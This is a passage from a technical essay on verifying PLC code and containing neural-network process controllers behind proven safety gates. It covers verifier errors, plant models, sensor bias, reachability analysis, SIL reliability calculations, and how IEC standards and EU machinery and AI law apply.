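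In *K-ESBMC*, Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior (2026) searched for less obvious errors by writing a separate interpreter that runs ladder diagrams scan by scan. They checked its timers and counters against the code that OpenPLC uses, and found that the timers in their first version fired one scan early. They then compared the corrected interpreter with ESBMC, the verifier underlying these tools, on 13 programs. Their results matched on ten. The other three all used timers, and OpenPLC's behaviour showed that ESBMC was wrong on them.

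In the most serious error, ESBMC certified a stairwell light program as safe even though the program breaks its safety rule. The rule allows the light only while the motion sensor is active or someone has switched it on with a button, but a timer keeps the light on after the person has left and the sensor has cleared. ESBMC left the timer out of its translation, so the light never came on in its model.

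The other two errors were false alarms about a traffic light. ESBMC let the timers' outputs take any value, so all four phases could be active at once, which cannot happen with a real chain of timers. The results for ESBMC-PLC+ also list a traffic light as "unsafe", with a violation found in 14 ms. If it is the same program, that violation is probably a false alarm too.

If a gate must pause before reversing a motor, a proof that skips the timer is worthless, because the pause is what needs proving. ESBMC-PLC+ adds timer models for graphical diagrams, which should prevent some of these errors, but nobody has proved that its translation matches the PLC standard. An engineer can easily put a known fault in the gate and confirm that the verifier finds it, or ask the verifier for a scan in which each output switches on, which would have exposed the empty translation. A second verifier with a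 separately written translator would also help. The evidence is stronger for gates that use only contacts and latches, because *K-ESBMC* mathematically proves its interpreter's rules for those elements. Its rules for timers and counters are supported by tests rather than proofs.

Even a correct translation reveals only faults that break a stated rule. Dantas and colleagues introduced 60 single faults into two of the programs. Forty of the faults changed what the program did, but checking the safety rules detected only 11 of those (27%). In a second set of small programs, where the rules were written to cover the parts under test, checking them detected 32 of 73 faults (44%). A gate that keeps both contactors off forever would pass the motor proof, so the engineer also has to prove that the gate lets permitted commands through. Lanotte and colleagues call this property transparency.

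### Adding the plant to the proof

The motor proof concerns only the controller's outputs. To prove that a tank never overflows, an engineer also needs equations for the water. Garcia, Mitsch and Platzer (2019), in *HyPLC*, translate Structured Text into hybrid programs, which combine control code with differential equations, and back again. They use a theorem prover called KeYmaera X to prove statements of the form

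A → [(control; plant)*] S.

This means that if the plant starts in a state that satisfies A, S holds after any number of rounds. In each round, the control code runs once and the plant then evolves for up to one cycle. Because a round may end at any moment within the cycle, S also holds between scans.

Garcia and colleagues applied this to a simplified program from the water-treatment testbed that Lanotte and colleagues later simulated. The program closed a tank's inlet valve at a fixed level. KeYmaera X found that the tank could still overflow, because nothing limited how much water could enter before the next scan. The pump could also drain the first tank while it refilled the second. In the repaired version, the valve closes when

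f > (H − x)/ε,

where f is the rate at which the inflow raises the level, x is the level, H is the limit and ε is the cycle time. In other words, the valve closes if the present inflow would fill the remaining space before the next scan. The researchers proved this version safe and translated it back into PLC code. They also proved that their translation rules preserve safety, which answers part of the concern that *K-ESBMC* raises.

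The repaired rule still depends on the plant model, in which valves open and close instantly. In the tank with the slow valve, where the level rises at up to 20 mm/s and the cycle is 100 ms, this rule would start to close the valve only 2 mm below the limit. The level would rise another 50 mm during the 5 s the valve takes to close, so the tank would overflow by about 5 cm. Every step of the proof would be correct, but its equations would describe a valve that closes instantly.

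Garcia and colleagues also compared their program with four days of records from the testbed. The recorded commands differed from the repaired program's in 238 of about 40,000 stretches of data, and from the original program's in 439. Most of the differences occurred during start-up or near a switching level. This comparison tests only the commands, so it does not validate the plant model's equations for the water. Garcia and colleagues describe another tool, VeriPhy, that generates verified code with a safe fallback and monitors whether the plant behaves as expected. Such a monitor could detect the slow valve in operation, because the water level would keep rising after the command to close.

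### What happens outside the model

A proof about tank levels assumes that the limit H someone entered is correct. If a modification lowers the overflow pipe by 10 cm and nobody updates H, the gate will still enforce the old limit, and the tank may overflow.

The proof usually covers the source code, but the controller runs a compiled version. A compiler error could remove the check, and rounding can change the result of a comparison. Garcia and colleagues assume exact arithmetic, which a PLC does not have. They suggest using interval arithmetic, in which the program calculates a lower and an upper bound instead of a single rounded number.

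Some dangers arise after the outputs leave the controller. The motor proof shows that the two outputs are never on together, but contactors take time to move. Suppose the forward contactor takes 30 ms to open and the reverse one 20 ms to close. If the gate turns the forward output off and the reverse output on in the same scan, both contactors are closed for 10 ms and short-circuit the supply. An engineer has to include these times in the model, or add a pause and a mechanical interlock.

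The model's timing can be wrong. ESBMC-PLC+ measures timers in scans, so a 500-scan pause lasts 5 s if every scan takes 10 ms, but 3.5 s if every scan takes 7 ms. ESBMC-PLC+ and HyPLC both model the controller as running a single task. Such a model cannot represent an interrupt that overwrites an output after the gate has run, although Dantas and colleagues consider the simplification cautious.

### A biased level sensor

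Suppose the tank's level sensor is badly calibrated and reads 50 mm low. The gate starts to close the valve when the reading reaches 1.946 m, exactly as its proven rule requires, but the true level is then 1.996 m. The level can rise another 54 mm before the valve has closed, so it can reach 2.05 m. That is 50 mm over the limit, which equals the sensor's error.

If the reading is never wrong by more than a small amount e, an engineer can restore the guarantee by lowering the trigger by e. An error of up to 10 mm therefore requires a trigger at 1.936 m. Larger faults require more sensors. With two, the gate can use the higher reading, which prevents an overflow unless both read too low. But a sensor stuck at a high reading would then keep the valve closed and stop production.

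With three sensors, the gate can use the middle reading. If at most one sensor is wrong by more than e, the middle reading either comes from an accurate sensor or lies between the readings of the two accurate ones, so it is within e of the true level. The proof no longer has to assume that a particular sensor is accurate.

This assumption fails if the sensors share a cause of error. Many level sensors measure the pressure at the bottom of the tank and convert it to a depth. If the plant switches to a liquid that is 5% lighter, three such sensors will all read 5% low, showing 1.946 m when the true level is 1.946 / 0.95 = 2.048 m. A radar sensor at the top would not have this error, though foam might distort its reading. If two of the three sensors measure pressure, the middle reading is still wrong, so the gate should also treat a large difference between the readings as a fault. Comparing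 the rise in level with the measured inflow would reveal a stuck sensor but not a constant bias, which leaves the rate of rise unchanged.

### The case for proving the network

The proofs so far about the gate are robust because they hold for any network output, even random numbers. But people who favour proving properties of the network itself can reasonably object that these proofs don't show that the network can control a plant well.

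Their best argument concerns plants without an easy fallback, which may include the heat-producing reactor. If someone could prove that a particular network keeps the reactor below 150 °C from every normal starting state, the plant could run without a fallback as long as the proof's assumptions held.

A proof about the network can also cover goals, such as bringing the temperature to its target within ten minutes, whereas a gate's proof usually covers only what must never happen. The network's proof adds nothing to the scan time and causes no switching between controllers. If the proof fails, it can produce a counterexample before the network is installed, and the engineer can add that case to the training data instead of discovering it when the gate intervenes and spoils a batch.

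### Following a set of states through the loop

The usual method is reachability analysis. It follows a whole set of plant states at once:

1. Choose a starting set, such as all tank levels between 1.4 and 1.6 m.
2. Calculate a set that contains every command the network could give for those states.
3. Use the plant's equations to calculate a set that contains every state the plant could pass through during one control period under those commands.
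4. Repeat from the states possible at the end of the period.

If none of these sets crosses a limit, the plant cannot cross that limit during the time analysed. If the set at the end of some period fits inside the starting set, the same argument applies from there, so the proof covers all later time.

The calculated sets are larger than the true ones, and the excess can grow at every step. Suppose x is the deviation from the target level in millimetres, and in each period the network commands a change of u = −x/2. The new deviation is x + u = x/2, so the true range halves each time. A simple analysis keeps separate ranges for x and u. If x is between −10 and 10, then u is between −5 and 5, and adding the ranges gives −15 to 15. This range includes impossible cases in which the level is too high and the network raises it further. After five periods, the calculated range is about ±76 mm, while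 the true one is ±0.3 mm.

Better tools track how the command depends on the state. They can also split the starting set into smaller pieces and analyse each separately, which takes longer. If a calculated set crosses a limit, the network may be unsafe or the calculation may be too loose. Tools such as CORA therefore also simulate individual runs to look for a real violation. If they find neither a proof nor a violation, the result is inconclusive.

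### The ARCH competition

Researchers compare such tools every year in the ARCH competition, which has a category for plants controlled by neural networks. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, in which four tools ran on the same hardware, on 12 benchmarks unchanged from the year before. Four of the benchmarks illustrate their scale.

| Benchmark | Plant variables | Network | What the proof must show |
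|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 5 layers of 20 neurons | The car keeps a safe distance for 5 s after the car ahead brakes |
| Cart with a rotating weight | 4 | 3 hidden layers of 20 neurons | The cart reaches a target region within 5 s |
| Unicycle model of a car | 4 | 1 hidden layer of 500 neurons | The car reaches a target region within 10 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 3, plus the previous advice | 9 networks, each with 5 hidden layers of 20 neurons | Two aircraft avoid a near collision |

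These networks are about as large as the ones that fit inside a PLC's scan. The example with two hidden layers of 64 neurons has fewer hidden neurons than the unicycle's network. The plants, however, have far fewer variables than industrial ones. A distillation column can easily need dozens of variables to describe the temperatures and compositions along its height, and Google's cooling controller reads thousands of sensors.

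The starting sets can be small too. In the unicycle benchmark, each position coordinate varies by 0.05, and the speed and the angle by 0.01 each. Covering a range of one unit in all four variables would take 20 × 20 × 100 × 100 = 4 million boxes of that size. A tool may be able to complete the proof for larger boxes, but the work still grows quickly with the number of variables.

For benchmarks of this size, computing time seems manageable. JuliaReach's *ARCH2025 AINNCS*, a package for reproducing one tool's results from 2025, gives a running time of at most two hours for the full set of benchmarks. *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) records tools running up to ten times faster than in the previous year. But Sasaki and colleagues point out that verifying a network is NP-complete, so every known exact method can take exponentially longer as the network grows. They also say that current methods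 cannot yet handle the very large networks in many real applications.

A PLC holds its outputs constant until the next scan, but immrax, one of the four tools, can analyse only controllers that respond continuously. Its developers therefore omitted this hold from every benchmark. A proof that omits the hold would not detect oscillation in a plant that is stable under continuous control but starts to oscillate when each command is held for 100 ms.

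### After retraining

Unlike the gate's proof, a proof about the network applies only to one set of weights θ, so someone has to repeat it whenever the weights change. A two-hour proof could be practical even for Luo and colleagues' cooling controllers, which are retrained daily. But if the result were inconclusive, the engineer would have to decide by the next morning whether the new network was unsafe or the analysis was too loose.

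Both kinds of proof depend on the sensors, and both need a plant model if they concern levels or temperatures. If a valve closes more slowly than the model predicts, both the gate and the proven network can fail. Only rules about the commands themselves, such as the one for the motor, need no plant model.

The two proofs can work together. An engineer could try to prove that the network's commands will always pass the gate under normal conditions. The gate would then rarely interrupt production, but would still check commands if a disturbance took the plant outside those conditions. The gate's guarantee would still hold after the network was retrained, but an engineer would need a new proof to guarantee that the gate seldom intervenes.

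Some tools already serve both purposes. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) lists ESBMC among the general software verifiers that researchers use on neural networks, and *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) applies HyPLC's prover to a neural controller for a car.

If effort is limited, the gate should be verified first, because its proof is quick and stays valid longer. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, co-written by Taylor Johnson, who also co-wrote the competition report, recommends concentrating proofs on components and interfaces that are simple enough to analyse. The paper is mainly about very large models, so it is a weaker argument against verifying a controller with a hundred neurons.

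### Larger plants and measured model errors

The case for proving networks would become much stronger if researchers verified one on an industrial plant of realistic size. The proof would have to cover the normal operating range, not just a small box of starting states, and include the scan delay and the slow valves. It would also help to know how long the proof takes to repeat after retraining and how often the attempt is inconclusive. Retraining would no longer be a serious objection if a column with 50 variables needed only a night of computing, but engineers would have to rely on gates for most plants if the tools still failed at ten.

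Both approaches also need measured error bounds for plant models. An engineer can test a bound on recorded data. For each scan, the model predicts a set of possible next states from the measured state and the command, and the engineer counts how often the next measurement falls outside that set. As with timing overruns, it takes a very long record without misses to show that they are rare. After 300,000 scans without a miss, a plant with a 100 ms cycle could still leave the predicted set about nine times a day. Successive scans are also much alike, so they provide weaker evidence than the same number of independent scans would.

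The data should therefore include disturbances, worn valves and product changes, as well as long quiet periods. The engineer should set the bound wider than the largest error seen and keep checking it while the plant runs. If the plant leaves the predicted set, the proofs no longer apply, and the fallback should take over while some margin remains.

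## Whether a safety assessor can accept the arrangement

Where a control failure could injure someone, an independent assessor usually has to agree that the protection is adequate. Assessors work from functional safety standards, above all IEC 61508, whose current edition dates from 2010. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, says that this edition does not permit artificial intelligence. She bases this on qualities the standard expects of safety software, such as a correct specification, freedom from design faults, simplicity and predictable behaviour. A trained network has no specification apart from its training data, and nobody can review it line by line.

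Containment avoids this obstacle because the assessor never has to trust the network.

### No safety credit for the network

A malfunction of the ordinary control system can trigger the safety systems, as Lundteigen explains, so the risk analysis has to allow for it. A contained learned controller belongs to the control system, and the argument to the assessor has three steps:

1. The network could send any command at any moment, so the risk analysis gives it no credit for keeping the plant safe.
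2. The gate refuses every command that could lead to harm, and the fallback controller then keeps the plant within its limits.
3. The gate and the fallback, together with the sensors and actuators they rely on, meet the SIL that the risk analysis requires.

The argument applies only to rules that protect people or the environment. A rule that only reduces wear on a valve needs no SIL, so engineers can put it in separate, ordinary code, which leaves the assessor less to examine.

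The fallback can be much harder to assess than the gate. In the tank with the slow valve, the fallback only has to close the valve, but in the heat-producing reactor it might have to run the cooling for hours. A dangerous fault during that time could cause the accident the fallback is there to prevent.

A plant can also leave the rated protection to an existing shutdown system and treat the gate as ordinary equipment. The gate then needs no SIL, but the shutdown system must be able to handle how often the network and the gate let the plant reach a dangerous state. Yokogawa's controller at Yokkaichi ran with the plant's existing interlocks and emergency shutdown in place.

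The first step of the argument fails if the safety function uses anything the network produces. The reactor's gate needs an estimate of how much unreacted material remains. If a learned model supplies that estimate, the model is part of the safety function, and the assessor has to judge it as such. The same is true of a camera model that detects whether a hand is in the way of a press.

The second step depends on the hazard analysis, which is harder for a learned controller. Engineers often do this analysis in a workshop, where they ask what could deviate in each part of the plant and why. For conventional control, they might consider one valve that sticks open or one loop that fails. A learned controller that runs ten valves could set all of them wrongly at once. Even if each valve can only be open or closed, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, not counting differences in order and timing.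 Rules about the plant's state, such as a maximum pressure, are easier to defend here than a list of forbidden commands, because they cover combinations nobody discussed.

### What the assessor has to see

The assessor will first want evidence of independence, meaning that the network cannot interfere with the gate or bypass it. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the software part of the standard's third edition, includes an annex on preventing interference between software elements on one computer. The annex treats independence in memory and in time separately, and isolation measurements from the real controller would belong under these headings. Independence also means that one fault, such as a bad reading from a shared level sensor, should not defeat both the control and the protection.

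The gate also needs a disciplined development process. Hardware fails at random, so engineers can estimate a failure rate, but a programming error causes the same failure whenever the same situation arises. The standard addresses such errors mainly by setting requirements for specification, design, reviews, testing and tools, which become stricter at higher SILs. According to Lundteigen, the standard highly recommends certified tools and strongly typed programming languages at every level, and automated checks of error-prone code at SIL 3 and 4. A proof that the gate never sends a forbidden command helps, but the assessor will also ask who decided which commands to forbid.

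These requirements favour simple gates. Lundteigen reports that ABB does not allow loops in Structured Text programs for SIL applications on its safety controllers. The tank's fixed trigger is a single comparison, so the restriction doesn't affect it. A gate that simulates the plant 50 scans ahead would normally use a loop, so its designers would have to write out all 50 steps or choose another platform. Such a gate gives the learned controller more room to operate, but it is harder to assess.

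The response time must run from the change in the plant to the end of the actuator's movement. The tank level can rise by 0.054 m in that time. If wear lengthens the valve's closing time from 5 s to 8 s, the rise becomes 0.02 × (0.2 + 4) = 0.084 m, and a gate that triggers at 1.946 m lets the level reach 2.03 m, above the tank's 2.0 m limit. An assessor would therefore ask how often the plant measures the closing time.

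Finally, the assessor needs to see diagnostics (tests the equipment runs on itself) and a procedure for controlling changes. A note in IEC's 2025 draft of the general requirements suggests presenting all the evidence as a safety case, a documented argument that the system meets every relevant requirement in its intended environment. The draft also sets minimum levels of independence for the people who verify, validate and assess the system.

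### Rare and frequent demands

The required reliability depends on how often the plant needs the safety function. Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) gives the standard's definitions. A function is in low demand mode if the plant needs it no more than once a year, and in high demand mode if more often. In continuous mode, the function keeps the plant safe as part of normal operation. Lundteigen's text instead counts exactly one demand a year as high.

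For rare demands, the standard sets bands for the average probability that the function fails when needed. For frequent demands and continuous mode, it sets bands for the rate of dangerous failures.

| SIL | Rare demands: average probability of failure on demand | Frequent demands or continuous mode: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
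| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

Suppose a gate has a single channel, meaning that nothing takes over if it fails. Counting its sensor and valve, it suffers dangerous hidden failures at a rate λ of 0.01 a year, and technicians find and repair them in a test once a year. A failure that occurs at a random time stays hidden for half a year on average. With τ for the time between tests, the average probability that the gate has failed when the plant needs it is

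λτ/2 = 0.01 × 1/2 = 0.005.

This is in the SIL 2 band for rare demands. Divided over the 8,760 hours in a year, the failure rate is 0.01/8,760, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, which is only SIL 1 for frequent demands. The same equipment gets a lower grade when the plant relies on it more often.

The gate narrowly misses SIL 2 for frequent demands; its failure rate would need to be 13% lower. More frequent testing would not help, because it would not change the failure rate. Monthly tests would reduce the probability of failure on demand to about 0.0004, but that is in the SIL 3 band for infrequent demands. Diagnostics could help if they find a fault and bring the plant to a safe state before the next demand. If they caught 90% of the dangerous failures, the remaining rate would be about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ an hour, which is within SIL 2 and close to SIL 3. A SIL claim needs more than these figures, because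 each SIL also sets requirements for the hardware's structure and for software development.

### How a learned controller changes the grade

The number of accidents matters more than the grades. When demands are rare, engineers estimate the accident rate by multiplying the frequency of demands by the probability of failure. With one demand a year, the example gate would allow about one accident every 200 years.

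When demands are frequent, this multiplication gives impossible results. At 1,000 demands a year, it predicts five accidents a year from a gate that fails once a century. *Hazardous event rate*, a blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, correctly states that accidents cannot happen more often than the safety function's own undetected dangerous failures. Another of the company's posts, *Hardware Reliability Metrics*, says the low-demand approximation assumes that tests are at least ten times as frequent as demands.

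A better estimate counts a failure as an accident only if a demand arrives before the next test. If demands arrive at random at an average rate d, the accident rate is about

λ · [1 − (1 − e^(−dτ))/(dτ)].

| Demands per year | Accidents per year by simple multiplication | Accidents per year by the better estimate | Average time between accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.00048 | 2,070 years |
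| 1 | 0.005 | 0.0037 | 270 years |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.0090 | 110 years |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.0100 | 100 years |

Suppose the gate has to act once in ten years under conventional control and ten times a year under a learned controller. With the same gate, accidents become almost 19 times as frequent. If the plant can tolerate one such accident in 1,000 years, the gate that was good enough for conventional control is no longer good enough. Beyond ten demands a year the accident rate hardly rises, because almost every hidden failure of the gate already leads to an accident.

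An assessor cannot detect this from the grade alone. Researchers at NTNU and SINTEF note that IEC 61511, the relevant standard for process plants, allows either measure for frequent demands. An engineer could therefore keep using the probability of 0.005 and call the gate SIL 2. The assessor should ask for the expected accident rate and how the engineer calculated it.

Counting demands also requires a definition of a demand. NTNU and SINTEF interpret a demand as a process state or event that requires the function to respond. If the network proposes the same dangerous command in 500 successive scans, that is better counted as one demand lasting five seconds. Most refused commands are probably not demands, because the gate may refuse a command that would only waste energy or wear out a valve. The plant's log therefore has to record what would have happened without the gate, as well as the refusal.

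The safest choice is to design the gate for frequent demands from the start. Showing that demands are rare takes roughly three years of operation without one, and a new network has no such record. Simulation can underestimate the demand rate for the same reasons that it overestimated the learned controller's performance in the energy system. A safety filter that corrects the network in ordinary operation may count as continuous mode, which uses the same bands as frequent demands.

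### Standards for AI in safety systems

Standards bodies have begun to describe how AI can fit into this system. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report with the number TR 5469, covers three uses:

- AI inside a safety function;
- conventional safety functions that keep AI-controlled equipment safe;
- AI as a tool for designing and developing safety functions.

The second use is containment. One section of the report covers mechanisms that detect a problem and switch away from the AI, as Simplex does, and another covers supervising a system with constraints that keep it within safe limits, as a gate does. These sections are good evidence that specialists regard the arrangement as legitimate. But a technical report provides information rather than requirements, so an assessor cannot certify a plant against it.

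The report also classifies AI technology by how well existing safety standards can handle it. Class I technology can meet those standards as they are. Class II cannot do so directly, but engineers can identify additional properties and methods that would make it acceptable. For class III, nobody yet knows a sufficient set of methods. A separate scale rates how much the AI affects the final system, and the report combines the two into a rough picture of the risk. A contained controller may therefore be acceptable even if its technology is in a difficult class, provided it cannot undermine the safety function.

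The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series is meant to turn this information into something assessors can apply. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German standards body's entry for Part 1, describes requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards. ISO/IEC's proposal for Part 2 describes guidance. According to the proposal, AI and functional safety specialists are writing the series together. Both descriptions keep the three uses, including conventional protection around a system that uses AI. Part 3 will give examples of application and could be the most useful part for plant engineers, but it was still a committee draft in April 2026.

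IEC 61508 is close to a third edition. IEC registered the final draft of Part 3, on software, on 1 June 2026. Voting on the final drafts of Parts 1, 2 and 3 closed on 13 November 2026. After the vote, IEC's entries still listed all three as in development, so the 2010 edition was still the published one at that stage. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition.

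In the drafts that IEC circulated for comment in 2025, Part 1 applies to class I software and, with the additional requirements of TS 22440, to class II software. It does not cover class III software, although under it SILs can apply to the hardware that runs software of any class. The draft scope of Part 3, as posted by BSI, the British standards body, has an incomplete sentence about classes II and III, so a reader cannot tell whether the document covers them. The final list of changes to Part 1 includes a clarification on AI, but the approved wording could be more or less restrictive than the 2025 text.

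The delay matters less for a contained controller, because its gate and fallback are conventional software, which the 2010 edition already covers. An engineer who wants to put a network inside the safety function has much more reason to wait.

### A certified virtual PLC

A safety certifier has already approved a controller that runs without dedicated safety hardware. Controls, Drives & Automation's *Fail-safe virtual controllers* (2025) reports that Siemens obtained a safety certificate for the Simatic S7-1500V F from TÜV, a group of German certification companies. The article describes the product as the first fail-safe virtual PLC on the market. The controller runs its safety functions on an industrial edge computer, whereas fail-safe controllers used to need specialised hardware.

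The certificate shows that a certifier can accept safety functions on a computer that also runs other software, so it is relevant to a gate that shares a computer in this way. However, the article does not give the certificate's SIL or conditions, and an engineer would need both before relying on it. A gate program written for the controller would still need its own assessment, as would its sensors, valves and response time.

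The certificate does not cover a learned controller. The same article describes AI at Audi, which uses Siemens' virtual PLCs in car-body production, but that AI inspects images of car bodies for weld spatter. Neither announcement reports certified AI control, although readers could easily get that impression from the two together.

### European law on machinery and AI

European Union law also treats a learned safety function differently from a conventional one. The Machinery Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027 and covers machines such as presses and conveyors, though not a chemical plant as a whole. One of its annexes lists safety components and embedded systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions. The manufacturer of such a component must involve a notified body in certifying it.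 A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to carry out assessments.

If a network stops a press when it detects a hand in camera images, it performs a safety function, so the listed category could apply. If the network only sets the pressing force, and a conventional light curtain stops the press when a hand interrupts the beam, the network performs no safety function. In that case, using machine learning does not by itself put the press in the listed category.

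It is less clear whether "self-evolving" includes a network whose weights stay fixed after delivery. The term could cover a network that evolved during training, or only one that learns in use. A manufacturer that relies on a fixed network for a safety function should settle this with a notified body early.

The second press still has to meet the Regulation's general requirements for control systems. A fault in the control system must not lead to a dangerous situation. The manufacturer has to set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment, and neither operators nor the machine's learning may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard. A machine with self-evolving behaviour must also stay within its defined task and space. A gate with fixed rules that the network cannot modify is a natural way to meet these requirements.

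The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, adds duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. As adopted in 2024, it classes an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that falls under certain EU laws and needs a third-party assessment. It separately lists safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The 2024 definition of a safety component also includes a component whose failure endangers people or property, even if it performs no safety function. A plant that relies on containment would therefore have to argue that the network's failure does not endanger anyone, because the gate stops its dangerous commands. The evidence for this argument is largely the same as for the SIL.

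An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses the Act itself lists, such as water supply, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU laws. Machine builders should check in the amended text whether the Act's duties apply to them directly or through the Machinery Regulation.

### Retraining

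Retraining a network inside a safety function would be a serious problem. ISO/IEC's report warns that continued learning undermines verification, because the network's behaviour moves away from what engineers tested. Retraining a contained network does not affect the safety argument for the gate.

But the safety case may have relied on other facts about the network, such as its running time or how often it needs the gate. Lundteigen describes change management as looking for any reason a proposed change could compromise safety, and says that engineers often have to return to an earlier phase of the work because of a change. Even a new setpoint may require a revised risk assessment. For containment, this suggests the following division.

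| Change | What needs another look |
|---|---|
| New weights, same network size, inputs and outputs | The demand rate |
| Larger network or new software to run it | Isolation and timing, if it shares a computer with the gate |
| Control of another actuator | The hazard analysis and the gate's rules |
| New product or wider operating range | The plant model, the recoverable set and the limits |
| Change to the gate, the fallback or their sensors | The assessment of the safety function |

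The demand rate is the difficult entry, because retraining can improve the network's average performance while making it more likely to propose a dangerous command. The old network's record is therefore little evidence of how the new one will behave. Luo and colleagues retrained their cooling controllers every day, so no version ran long enough to show that it made less than one demand a year. If the assessor has accepted the gate for frequent demands, retraining cannot invalidate the grade in this way. Otherwise, every new set of weights puts the assumed demand rate in doubt.

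The plant and the assessor could agree on limits in advance, perhaps fixing the network's inputs, outputs, memory and running time and capping the number of demands a month. The plant could then install new weights within these limits without asking the assessor again, and the system would hand control to the fallback if demands exceeded the cap. The fallback and the hand-over must work without the network, and the plant must record which weights were running at each demand.

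Such an agreement would also help under the Machinery Regulation. A change to a machine in service counts as a substantial modification only if, among other conditions, the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it. Whoever makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties. If the manufacturer's documents describe the permitted retraining, a plant owner who installs new weights is therefore less likely to take on those duties.

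### An assessment that others could examine

The argument for accepting containment is sound in principle, and the second use in TR 5469 supports it, but a worked case is missing. The published accounts of the Yokkaichi column and the cooling plants do not include a functional safety assessment that gives the network no credit and assigns a SIL to the protection around it.

A published assessment of even one such plant would answer most of the open questions. It would need to list the hazards, the SIL of each complete safety function and the assessor's assumed demand rate. It should also describe how isolation and response time were tested, and which changes to the network the assessor allowed without another review. A year or two later, the plant could publish the number of demands it recorded. If the demand rate stayed within the assumed limit through several rounds of retraining, other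 assessors would have a precedent to follow. If it was ten times higher, they would have good reason to insist on a gate rated for frequent demands.

An assessor's refusal would be as informative as an acceptance if it gave reasons. If the assessor refused because the gate shared a sensor with the network, engineers could correct that design fault. A much more serious objection would be that nobody could list the hazards of a controller that moves ten valves at once, and a better gate would not resolve it.
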